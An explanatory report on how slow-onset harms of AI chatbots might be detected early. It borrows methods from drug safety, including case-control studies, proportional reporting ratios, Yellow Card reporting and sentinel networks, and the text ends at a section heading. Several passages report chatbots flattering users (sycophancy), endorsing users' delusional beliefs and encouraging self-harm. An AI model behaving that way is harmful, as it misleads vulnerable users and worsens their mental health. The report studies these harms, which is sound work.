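# Detecting slow-onset harms of new AI products before long-term data exists

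## Why are harms that take years to appear so hard to see early?

A slow-onset harm becomes visible only after months or years of exposure to a product. The AI products of concern are mostly chatbots, and researchers and clinicians have suggested that their harms could include delusions, emotional dependence, lost skills and changes in how children develop. Long-term data on these harms do not exist yet. ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, came out only in November 2022, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times since. Most of the early evidence concerns chatbots and mental health, so conclusions about other AI products are weaker. The methods for finding slow harms early come largely from drug safety, where the problem is much older.

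### The DES case

Between 1940 and 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone estrogen, to prevent miscarriage, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (Herbst, 2015) cites an estimate that 2 to 4 million women in the United States took it. Their newborns looked normal. A controlled trial published in 1953 showed that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

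Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began to see a vaginal cancer called clear-cell adenocarcinoma in teenage girls and young women. The hospital had never diagnosed it in patients of that age. Arthur Herbst, a gynecologist there, and a colleague interviewed the patients' mothers. One mother mentioned that she had taken the drug DES during the pregnancy and wondered whether it was connected to the illness, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018).

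Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer then ran a case-control study, published in 1971. Such a study starts with people who have a disease and compares their histories with those of similar people who do not. According to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, the team matched each of the eight patients with four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all the women's mothers about drugs, bleeding in pregnancy, earlier miscarriages, smoking and X-rays. Sestili's *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* reports that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES and none of the 32 other mothers had.

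In seven of the eight groups of five mothers, exactly one mother had taken DES, and each time she was the patient's mother. If the drug made no difference, the probability of her being the patient's mother all seven times would be one-fifth to the seventh power, or about 1 in 78,000, so chance is a poor explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told doctors to stop using DES in pregnancy that year.

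The cluster of cancers and the mother's remark formed a signal. A signal is information suggesting a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof. Latency is the time from first exposure until someone can observe the harm. For DES it was about twenty years, since exposure came before birth and the average age at diagnosis was 19. Detection delay is the time from when a harm first occurs until someone able to act recognizes it. For DES this was about five years, counting from the first Boston cases.

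The team also had to account for confounding, in which a third factor produces a misleading association. Doctors prescribed DES to women who had bled in pregnancy or miscarried before, so the troubled pregnancies themselves might have caused the cancers. The interviews therefore covered bleeding and miscarriage. Both had a weaker link with the cancer than DES did, and some mothers in the comparison group had also experienced them.

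A rate could not be calculated from the eight cases alone, because that also requires the number of people exposed, and nobody had counted the women who took DES. Sestili gave a range of 500,000 to 2 million in 1977, while UChicago Medicine gives 4.8 million for the United States. The number of cases was no more certain, because it depended on ascertainment, or how many of the cases were noticed and recorded. Herbst helped to found a registry for the cancer in 1971. A report the next year covered 91 cases, and by 1981 the registry held nearly 500. The jump from 8 to 91 within a year must be due far more to the search for cases than to a rise in the disease.

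### Rare harms and common ones

Eight cases were enough because this cancer hardly occurs otherwise. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) found about 0.3 cases per million women per year at ages 40 to 49 among women born before the main years of DES use, including cancers of the cervix. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) followed some 4,650 daughters of women who had taken DES and found four cases, compared with the 0.1 expected from national rates.

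DES also caused a more ordinary harm, infertility, in far more women. In the same cohort, 33.3% of exposed women had been unable to conceive over a year or more of trying, against 15.5% of unexposed women. That is an excess of almost 18 in 100, while about 1 in 1,000 developed the cancer, so for every daughter with the cancer there were perhaps 180 whose infertility came from the drug. Yet a doctor who saw even ten infertile patients had no reason to suspect a pill their mothers had taken decades before. Researchers looked for such effects after the cancer cases had made them suspicious of DES.

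Breast cancer shows how long the uncertainty can last. Hoover and colleagues estimated the risk from age 40 at 3.9% in exposed women and 2.2% in unexposed women, but the margin of error nearly included no effect. A later American follow-up found a smaller excess, and a European study found none. More than fifty years after American doctors stopped giving the drug in pregnancy, the National Cancer Institute still says only that daughters of women who took it "may have" a slightly raised risk.

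*Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects* (Jick, 2008) explains that if an illness is rare and a drug causes it often, doctors may notice the link without a formal study. If the illness is common and the drug causes it rarely, even a randomized trial will miss the effect unless the trial is very large.

A product's harm is harder to detect when the condition it causes is already common. Suppose a product has a million users and harms 1 in 10,000 of them, causing 100 cases. If the condition otherwise affects one person in a million, doctors see about 100 cases where they expected one. If it otherwise affects one person in twenty, they expect 50,000 cases and see 50,100, and chance alone shifts a total of that size by about 200 in either direction. With far more users, the increase would stand out from chance variation, but confounding could still explain it. A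 rise of 0.2% could just as well come from a change in diagnostic habits or in the kind of people who sign up.

A harm is even harder to detect when it looks the same as the problem that led someone to use the product. *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions* (Stricker and Psaty, 2004) gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat that can themselves cause irregular heartbeat. Similarly, if a lonely person starts using a companion chatbot and grows lonelier, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is the cause.

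### Four candidate harms

The proposed harms of chatbots differ a good deal on both counts. The latencies in the table are rough judgements.

| Harm | Likely latency | How common without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Weeks to months | Uncommon, and conspicuous |
| Emotional dependence | Months | Loneliness and social withdrawal are common |
| Skill loss | Months to years | Very common, since unused skills fade anyway |
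| Effects on child development | Years, perhaps until adulthood | Social and learning difficulties are common and vary widely |

Delusions are the harm most like the DES cancer. They can begin quickly. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who started with his son's school assignment and within three weeks was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Relatives notice such a change, and many of the people affected see a doctor. But delusions are far more common than clear-cell cancer in teenagers, so a handful of cases is much weaker evidence that a product is causing them.

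Harm from emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to identify even though the dependence has, strictly speaking, no background rate, because it cannot occur without a chatbot. Strong attachment is not in itself an injury, and the things that would make it one, such as isolation or depression, have many other causes.

Cases of skill loss are hard to identify. A programmer who can no longer find a bug without help may not realize it, and would not go to a clinic about it. Effects on children are hard to isolate because by the time a six-year-old is sixteen, schools, phones and the chatbots themselves will all have changed, and there may be few sixteen-year-olds who grew up without AI to compare them with.

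Research so far has mostly covered the faster harms. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) sorted 119 articles by topic, including 36 on dependence, 15 on overreliance on chatbots for thinking and 7 on delusions. A single conceptual article argued that heavy use might impair children's social and emotional development. The slowest of these harms therefore seems to be the least studied, although the review searched for harms to mental health and probably missed some education research.

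### What latency does in a growing population

Rapid growth makes a long latency more dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a product has 100 million users at the start of year one, 300 million at the start of year two and 900 million at the start of year three. It harms 1 in 10,000 users, always exactly two years after they start using it. Nobody leaves, and stopping use does not undo the damage.

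| Time | Users so far | Cases visible | Cases already due |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year one | 100 million | 0 | 10,000 |
| End of year two | 300 million | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| End of year three | 900 million | 30,000 | 90,000 |

At the end of year one, even perfect surveillance would find no cases. The 10,000 cases visible at the end of year two all come from the first 100 million users. By the end of year three, 30,000 people are visibly harmed, and another 60,000 cases will appear even if the company withdraws the product that day.

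The worst point is the start of year three. The first cases have only just appeared when another 600 million people join, which immediately triples the number of cases to expect.

Using the wrong denominator can make the harm look even rarer. Dividing the 30,000 cases by all 900 million users gives a rate of 1 in 30,000. The correct denominator is the 300 million people who have used the product for at least two years, which gives a rate of 1 in 10,000.

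In reality, latencies vary, so some people would fall ill early, making the harm easier to detect. But no system catches every case, which makes detection harder. If one case in a hundred reaches somebody who records it, at the end of year two there would be 100 reports, scattered over the world, of a condition that some of those people would have had anyway.

The growth in the example is plausible. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users to 900 million in the year and a half before February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Its user base therefore grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported.

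### How AI products differ from drugs

Drug safety is only a partial guide, partly because AI products can be released much faster. A new drug normally goes through trials, then through regulators country by country, and then reaches patients one prescription at a time. A company can switch hundreds of millions of people to a new chatbot model within days, which leaves little time to notice harm in a small group before everyone else is exposed.

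An AI product can also change while its name stays the same. DES was the same molecule in 1945 and 1970, but someone who has used a chatbot for two years has used several models, and any model that harmed them may no longer be in service. A newer model may not remove the harm either. Diel and colleagues point to an OpenAI update of October 2025 that was meant to keep potentially harmful conversations from escalating, but that early independent analyses linked to risks of harm.

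Doctors could record the dose of DES even though it varied, but exposure to a chatbot is harder to measure. Conversations differ for every user, and Olisaeloka and colleagues count personalization and memory features among the things that may feed delusions. They also include sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Two people who each spend an hour a day with the same chatbot may therefore have quite different exposures.

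Health researchers can use prescription records to study a drug's effects, but they ordinarily have no access to records of chatbot use. Jick describes research at a Seattle health plan with about 300,000 members, whose pharmacies had all moved to computers by 1976. His group linked prescriptions to later hospital stays and found that estrogen taken after menopause raised the risk of cancer of the womb lining more than eightfold, and that the extra risk appeared only after four years of use. They could detect this slow-onset harm in a fairly small population because the pharmacies had recorded who took what, and for how long. AI companies have detailed conversation logs, which is more than any drug maker ever had, but the logs are not linked to medical histories.

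Finally, people take a drug for a known reason, but they use a chatbot for almost anything, and their reasons change over time. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a typical path from work or homework to personal, emotional or philosophical talk. This makes it hard to identify which users were exposed to a harmful kind of use, and an average over all users can hide the harm. Suppose that only one user in twenty treats the chatbot as a companion, and that doing so triples the risk of some condition. The risk across all users then rises by just 10%. White and colleagues had this problem with DES. They knew only the women's years of birth, so they had to treat a whole generation as exposed, and they warned that this could dilute or mask the true risk.

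### Three separate questions

Evidence about a suspected harm can help show whether something is happening, whether the product caused it, or how often it happens. Stricker and Psaty call these tasks detection, verification and quantification, and they complain that many signals in medicine never get past detection.

With DES, detecting the harm, investigating its cause and measuring its rate took different kinds of work. Alert doctors and one mother detected the harm. The case-control study gave strong evidence that DES was the cause, but it could not show how often exposed women were harmed, because the researchers had chosen how many healthy women to include. To measure that rate, investigators had to find thousands of women with documented exposure and follow them, which the National Cancer Institute began to fund in 1974.

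The same separation applies to chatbots. A psychiatrist's account of a patient who became deluded during weeks of heavy chatbot use helps with the first question. It helps little with the second because, as Olisaeloka and colleagues stress, an illness that is already developing may drive the heavy use, and it doesn't help with the third. A company's count of worrying conversations helps with the third because it comes with a denominator, but it cannot show what those users would have been like without the product.

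Regulators do not always need all three answers before they act. The FDA acted on DES in 1971 with good evidence on the first two questions but no reliable rate. The decision was easier because the drug did not work, so patients would have lost very little if the alarm had been false.

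## What can reports of individual cases reveal?

The mother who wondered about DES happened to be talking to doctors who were already looking for a cause. Few suspicions reach people who are investigating, so drug regulators collect them in large numbers through spontaneous reports. Users, relatives or professionals send in these reports of suspected harm voluntarily, without having to prove anything.

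### From reports to signals

If a patient's rash clears when she stops a drug and returns when she restarts it, that one report gives an assessor good reason to think the drug caused it. But large agencies receive too many reports to study each one closely, so they first screen them statistically.

As with DES, case reports usually lack both the number of people exposed and a full count of the cases, so researchers can rarely calculate a rate of harm from them. Disproportionality analysis is meant to get around both gaps by testing whether a harm makes up a larger share of reports for one product than for others.

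Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator holds 1,100 reports about chatbots.

| | Reports of delusions | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other chatbots | c = 30 | d = 870 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of reports for the one product by its share for the rest:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (30/900) = 3

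Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*, tried the method on British data. They counted a drug and a harm as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was 2 or more, and chance alone would produce such an imbalance less than about one time in twenty. The invented chatbot easily meets all three criteria. For 15 newly marketed drugs, the method produced 481 signals. About 70% were already known side effects, which shows that the method can find real ones. Another 13% came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed a closer look.

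A PRR of 3 does not mean that the chatbot triples the risk of delusions, because the PRR also depends on how many reports its users send about other problems. If they sent another 800 reports about failed payments, delusions would fall to 2% of the chatbot's reports and the PRR would fall to 0.6, even though the same number of people would have delusions.

Publicity can instead inflate the ratio. Suppose a newspaper story about delusions among users of this chatbot leads 40 people to report delusions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The chatbot now has 60 delusion reports out of 240, and its PRR rises to 7.5, although nobody's risk has changed. The margin of error doesn't reveal the distortion. The 95% range was roughly 1.7 to 5.2 before the story and is roughly 5 to 11 after it, so the inflated figure looks like stronger evidence.

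The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses the same four numbers but multiplies them crosswise, as ad/bc, which gives 3.2 here. General publicity about a harm distorts the ROR less than it distorts the PRR. If news stories tripled the delusion reports for every chatbot, the PRR would fall to 2.7, but the ROR would stay at 3.2 because the tripling cancels out. If the stories named one product and tripled only its delusion reports, its ROR would rise to 9.7.

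Both ratios are unstable when counts are small. Suppose a little-used chatbot has two reports, one of them about delusions. Delusions make up about one in 22 of all the reports, so the expected number of delusion cases in two reports is about 0.09. The one case is 11 times the expected number, but it is too little evidence to justify raising an alarm.

Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by assuming at first that the product is ordinary and moving away from that assumption only as data accumulate. A simple version adds one half to both the observed and the expected count. The ratio for the little-used chatbot then drops from 11 to 2.5, with a very wide margin of error. For the chatbot with 20 delusion reports and about 9 expected, the ratio only falls from 2.2 to 2.1. Shrinkage removes many false alarms that come from chance, but it doesn't correct for the effect of the newspaper story.

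### A fast harm and a common one

Spontaneous reports helped reveal a harm of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it, compared with one of about 4,600 infants given a placebo. There were too few cases to tell whether the vaccine was responsible.

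By early July 1999, the American reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described them that month in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the condition's normal rate, about 15 infants would have developed it within a week of a dose by coincidence. The 12 reports did not exceed that number, but a voluntary system catches only some cases, so they probably meant many more than 12 sick infants. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine on 16 July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

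Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, later confirmed the link with a case-control study. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose. That meant roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. Such a rare harm was detected in less than a year mainly because it occurred within days of vaccination, which had a known date. The same number of extra cases spread over two years would have looked like the normal background rate.

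Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that the drug company Merck sold in the United States as Vioxx from May 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis. A doctor whose 68-year-old patient had one would think of smoking or blood pressure, and would have little reason to report the painkiller.

Trials exposed the problem instead. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel compared it with a placebo, which ruled out that explanation. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005) that 46 of about 1,300 patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar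 events, compared with 26 of about 1,300 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after selling it for more than five years. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), who searched a health plan's records, estimated that there were 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

It is not unusual for five years to pass between a drug's approval and its first major safety event. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs, of which 71 later came off the market or received a serious warning or safety notice from the FDA. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. ChatGPT will have been out for that long in early 2027.

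Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) measured a different interval in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal in any country. The median was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades. Much of the delay in drug safety therefore comes after somebody has noticed the harm. For 72% of the products, the supporting evidence was anecdotal reports.

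Both studies include only harms that somebody eventually found and acted on. Including the harms that nobody has found yet would make the delays longer.

### The Human Line Project's 185 accounts

AI chatbots have no reporting system on this scale. The nearest equivalent is a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues at King's College London analysed responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and empty or very thin responses, they kept 185 of 237 accounts. People described their own experience in 95 of these, and a relative, partner or friend wrote the other 90.

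Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 102 accounts (55%) described chatbot-associated delusions, meaning fixed false beliefs that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused the delusions. More than half of the 102 accounts involved grandiose beliefs, and almost half involved the belief that the AI was conscious. Fifty also described the chatbot endorsing the person's beliefs.

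The 55% figure cannot be converted into an estimate of risk, because everyone who filled in the form had already decided that a chatbot had done harm, and most had found a group known for helping with this problem. ChatGPT was named in 68% of the accounts, but this doesn't show that it is riskier than other chatbots, because it had most of the users. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025. A product with that share of users and average risk would appear in the accounts about as often as ChatGPT did.

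Even deciding what counted as a delusion was hard. The raters agreed on 71% of accounts before the third rater stepped in. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.52. Morrin and colleagues call this moderate and suggest that short accounts written after the event often left out how firmly the person held the belief. Kappa was only 0.35 for whether the episode was the person's first mental illness. The raters agreed perfectly on suicide deaths.

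The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, which the researchers take as a hint that risk may build up over sustained use. The median is weak evidence for this. Only 64 accounts gave a duration, 59 of them first-hand. It also measures how long people had used a chatbot rather than how long the harm took to appear, and many people who came to no harm had also been using chatbots for a year by late 2025.

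The first-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that they could almost come from separate studies.

| Feature | First-hand | Second-hand | A likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | The form for relatives and friends asked about it directly |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | The same form asked about this too |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | People with a delusion often cannot see that they have one |
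| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | The form for relatives and friends did not ask |

The last row shows that 32% of all 185 accounts mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but half of the accounts came through a form that didn't ask about this, so some diagnoses may be missing. Among people writing about themselves, 55% mentioned one. That fits with existing illness making people vulnerable to chatbots, but also with illness causing both the chatbot use and the delusions.

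The accounts are still useful. They show what the suspected harm looks like, and therefore which questions a better system should include. They also make it hard to argue that the phenomenon is limited to a few famous cases. Morrin and colleagues describe the work as preliminary signal detection, which seems right.

### Counting news stories

Newspapers are another source of cases, but they select them differently. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 separate cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 were about a death by suicide. Suicide deaths came up in four of the Human Line Project's 185 accounts. Neither proportion measures how often chatbot users die by suicide, but the gap between them shows how much a result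 can depend on where the cases come from.

Lawsuits explain part of the difference. Of the 45 articles for which the reviewers recorded an entry on legal action, 42 referred to a lawsuit, and lawsuits give reporters named people, documents and chat logs. Chung and colleagues also calculated their percentages by article, so a case that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. A doctor assessing a drug reaction would want records and other possible explanations, but only one of 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical records, and only four of 71 mentioned any other explanation for what had happened.

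Public databases of AI incidents collect such stories, but their totals are easy to misread. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs one that software fills from news articles. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The matching entries, which concern self-harm rather than delusions, numbered 8 in 2024 and 77 in 2025.

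Once the researchers removed duplicates and general articles that described no particular event, the almost tenfold rise in entries became a rise from one case in 2024 to three in 2025. The OECD software groups articles that appear within four days of one another, so one death can produce separate entries for the death itself, a lawsuit a few months later and a feature about the lawsuit.

In the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit stories and editors check them, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harmful events in them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of those events came from two entries. One was a story about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

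The number of entries in a database can rise because more people use chatbots, harm per user increases, people report a larger share of the harm, or each case produces more entries. These factors multiply, so if use triples, the share of cases that reach the news doubles, and each case produces 60% more entries, the count rises almost tenfold even though harm per user hasn't changed.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in chatbot use from changes in the risk per conversation. From OpenAI's published figures and estimates of web traffic, they calculated that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these in 2024 and in 4 million in 2025. Bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while conversations tripled, so the rate of bad responses per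 conversation fell to about 55% of its 2024 level.

That result is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the estimate of improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. It also measures bad responses, which are not the same as injuries. The simulation gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling, and about a 10% probability that both were growing. In the remaining runs, the trend was too small to classify. Still, the simulation suggests that harm per use probably fell, while a reader who saw only the figures 8 and 77 would guess that it rose.

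News databases are even worse at finding slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to be included: somebody has to detect the harm, blame it on AI, make a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it. If each filter let through half the cases, one in 64 would reach the database. A teenager's death may pass most of the filters, but a programmer's gradual loss of skill would probably go undetected, so a lack of entries on skill loss is not evidence that skills are unaffected.

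### Britain's Yellow Card scheme

Britain already has an official reporting route that covers some AI products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which dates from 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. The scheme takes reports on medicines and medical devices, and anyone can send one, according to the government page *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014).

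Whether an app counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims it does. In guidance from January 2026, the MHRA gives the example of tools that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, and it invites Yellow Card reports on the digital mental health tools it regulates. Other tools count as wellbeing or lifestyle products. A general chatbot sold as an assistant makes no medical claim, so it would normally fall outside the Yellow Card scheme, even if a user talks to it about depression every night. Most of the accounts the Human Line Project collected are about general chatbots.

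Few people would think of using the Yellow Card scheme anyway. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, held focus groups and interviews for the MHRA with 200 people, including 30 professionals such as GPs, therapists and social workers. When participants discussed where to report harm from a mental health app, none named the scheme unprompted. Yet 59 of the 131 adults in the focus groups had had a bad reaction to a medicine or device. In earlier unpublished research for the MHRA, 14% of the public felt they knew "a little" or "a lot" about the scheme.

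Better advertising would solve only part of this. Most participants said they would stop using an app that seemed to be harming them, and probably delete it. Some doubted that a regulator would act, or felt they had no right to complain about something free. One called reporting "a hard thing to do if you were in a bad place". Humphreys and colleagues also found that users might never connect the harm with the app, because many other things affect mental health. This last obstacle is the hardest to remove when a harm develops slowly, because a person who has grown lonelier over a year can attribute the change to many other things that happened in that time.

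Reform is under way, though mainly for AI in healthcare. A national commission on the subject heard complaints about underreporting and about people not knowing that the scheme exists (HTN, *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). In September 2026 it recommended improving the scheme and updating the definition of a medical device (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The government has accepted the recommendations (MHRA, *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you*, 2026). The MHRA also plans to simplify Yellow Card reporting as part of its strategy for 2030 (Marshall, *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*, 2026). A new definition might cover some chatbots that people use for therapy, but it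 would have to be very broad to cover a general assistant.

A proposal that comes closer to general chatbots starts from the illness rather than the product's legal status. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) consider whether psychiatry should recognise AI-associated psychosis as a distinct condition. They argue that regulators such as the MHRA could then begin to log cases much as they log drug side effects. They also give reasons to hold back. The name implies a cause that nobody has proved, existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, and a focus on psychosis could hide other kinds of harm. An official label would also make doctors look for the condition, so recorded cases would rise even if the true number did not.

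### Would disproportionality analysis work for chatbots?

Even if a regulator opened the Yellow Card scheme to every chatbot and people used it, calculating the PRR would require things that drug regulators take for granted.

One is a stable product. In the invented example, the chatbot with 20 delusion reports out of 200 might have run on two models during the year. If one model accounts for 15 of 50 reports and the other for 5 of 150, the first has a PRR of 9 and the second a PRR of 1, so the combined PRR of 3 describes neither model. Users often don't know which model they were talking to, and the Human Line Project's form for relatives had a question about the platform but not the model. The company knows, so it could attach the version to each report automatically.

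Drug regulators also share a dictionary of tens of thousands of standard terms for symptoms and illnesses. It has terms for delusions, but it was not written for dependence on a chatbot or for losing the habit of thinking a problem through. Loosely defined terms can lead to coding errors that hide a signal. If whoever codes the 1,100 invented reports misses 30% of the real delusions and wrongly finds delusions in 10% of the other reports, the first chatbot will have 32 apparent cases in 200 reports and the others will have 108 in 900. The PRR will fall from 3 to 1.3, and the signal will disappear. The disagreements between the King's College London raters suggest that errors on this scale are possible, although some were only over whether a delusion was clearly or possibly present.

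The most serious difficulty is choosing a comparison group. A drug regulator can compare one drug with thousands of others that act on the body in different ways. But there are only a few big chatbots, and they are similar. If all of them caused delusions at the same rate, each would have a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of about 1, and the method would not detect the harm. Comparing chatbots with video games or dating apps would avoid this problem, but those products attract different people who complain about different things. A companion chatbot might have a high PRR for loneliness simply because lonely people choose it.

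Disproportionality analysis therefore can't show whether chatbots as a class cause delusions. It might show whether delusions make up a larger share of the reports about one model than of the reports about the model it replaced. To collect these reports, the app would need a report button, a short fixed list of harms, and an automatic record of the model and date. Many of the people whom Humphreys and colleagues interviewed wanted a report button. Comparing two models under the same brand name would also reduce the effect of publicity, since a news story about ChatGPT rarely reaches users of only one version. The comparison would still be misleading if the older model had more time to harm people.

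A system like that could catch an update that makes people ill within weeks. It would be much less useful for a harm that takes two years to appear, because nobody could attribute the report to any one of the models the person had used.

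## What can clinicians notice before anyone else?

A doctor who suspects that a product has made someone ill can examine the patient, test for drugs, read earlier records and ask the family when the trouble began. Nobody can make these checks on an anonymous report from a web form. Doctors also talk to one another, and when a harm comes on quickly, these conversations can be enough to expose it within weeks.

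### The vaping outbreak of 2019

On 10 July 2019, Wisconsin's health department learned of five previously healthy adolescents with severe lung injuries who had all used e-cigarettes before falling ill. On 25 July, the department and a children's hospital alerted clinicians and held a news conference. After the news conference, parents took another teenager with similar symptoms to the hospital, according to KFF Health News' *Meet The Health Officials Who Alerted The World*.

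By 14 August the department had 30 reports. Using a draft case definition, which sets out who counts as a case, officials had confirmed 15 and were still investigating the other 15. The CDC (2019) gave American clinicians these figures when it urged them to report similar illnesses. Investigators later found evidence linking the injuries to vitamin E acetate in informally sold cartridges of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis.

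Several circumstances helped doctors notice the lung injuries. Symptoms worsened over days or weeks, so patients could still remember what they had inhaled. Lung failure is rare in healthy teenagers, and the damage showed on a chest X-ray. Even so, the first alarm was about vaping in general, and the evidence later pointed to an ingredient in some cartridges. Similarly, a psychiatrist who writes "ChatGPT" in a patient's notes may not know which model or feature was responsible.

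Chatbot-associated delusions can also begin quickly, but no scan confirms them. Psychiatrists often see delusions, so a delusional patient who uses a chatbot is easy to overlook.

### How a sentinel network works

If the five teenagers had lived in five different states, each doctor would have seen only one puzzling patient. A sentinel network is meant to connect such cases by having a fixed group of clinicians regularly report whether they have seen a specified condition.

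The British Paediatric Surveillance Unit (BPSU) has run a surveillance system for rare childhood conditions in the UK and Ireland since 1986. Researchers who want to study a condition start with a case definition that a busy doctor can apply quickly. One entry in the BPSU's *Reporting Instructions & Case Definitions* (2019) covers any child under 16 with HIV infection, and any child whose mother had been diagnosed with HIV by the time of the birth, so the doctor can report a case without judging what caused it.

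Around the first of each month, the British Paediatric Surveillance Unit emails the consultants (senior specialists) on its list. They either enter the cases they saw in the previous month or press a button marked "Nothing to report", and they get weekly reminders until they respond. The unit does not count silence as a report of no cases, according to its *Data platform* page. A doctor who reports a case then fills in a questionnaire about the patient. The researchers use the answers to remove errors and duplicates, and divide the confirmed cases by the number of children in the area.

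Suppose a network covers 2 million children, 79% of its doctors reply each month, and it confirms 30 cases in a year. That is 1.5 cases per 100,000 children. If the doctors who didn't reply saw cases just as often, the true number is about 38, or 1.9 per 100,000. The network can make this correction only because doctors with no cases also reply "nothing to report", so it knows what share of doctors responded.

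The correction matters because the share of doctors who reply changes. The British Paediatric Surveillance Unit (BPSU) had a response rate of about 67% in 2023 and 79% in 2024, according to its *BPSU Five-Year Report 2021-2025* (2026). An increase of that size would raise reported cases by almost a fifth even if no more children fell ill. Doctors who do reply also miss cases. *Case ascertainment in active paediatric surveillance systems* (2019) found that recent BPSU studies had caught between 49% and 94% of cases, and these are upper estimates.

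Child psychiatrists have had a similar network since 2009, the Child and Adolescent Psychiatry Surveillance System (CAPSS), but fewer of them take part. McWilliams, Ayyash and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps between paediatric and psychiatric surveillance systems*, counted 695 members in 2021, against 958 child psychiatrists in the UK. In one study that used both networks, the return rate was 76% for psychiatrists and 93% for paediatricians. At the psychiatrists' rate, only about 55% of the country's child psychiatrists would respond to CAPSS in a given month.

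### Could a network watch for harms from AI?

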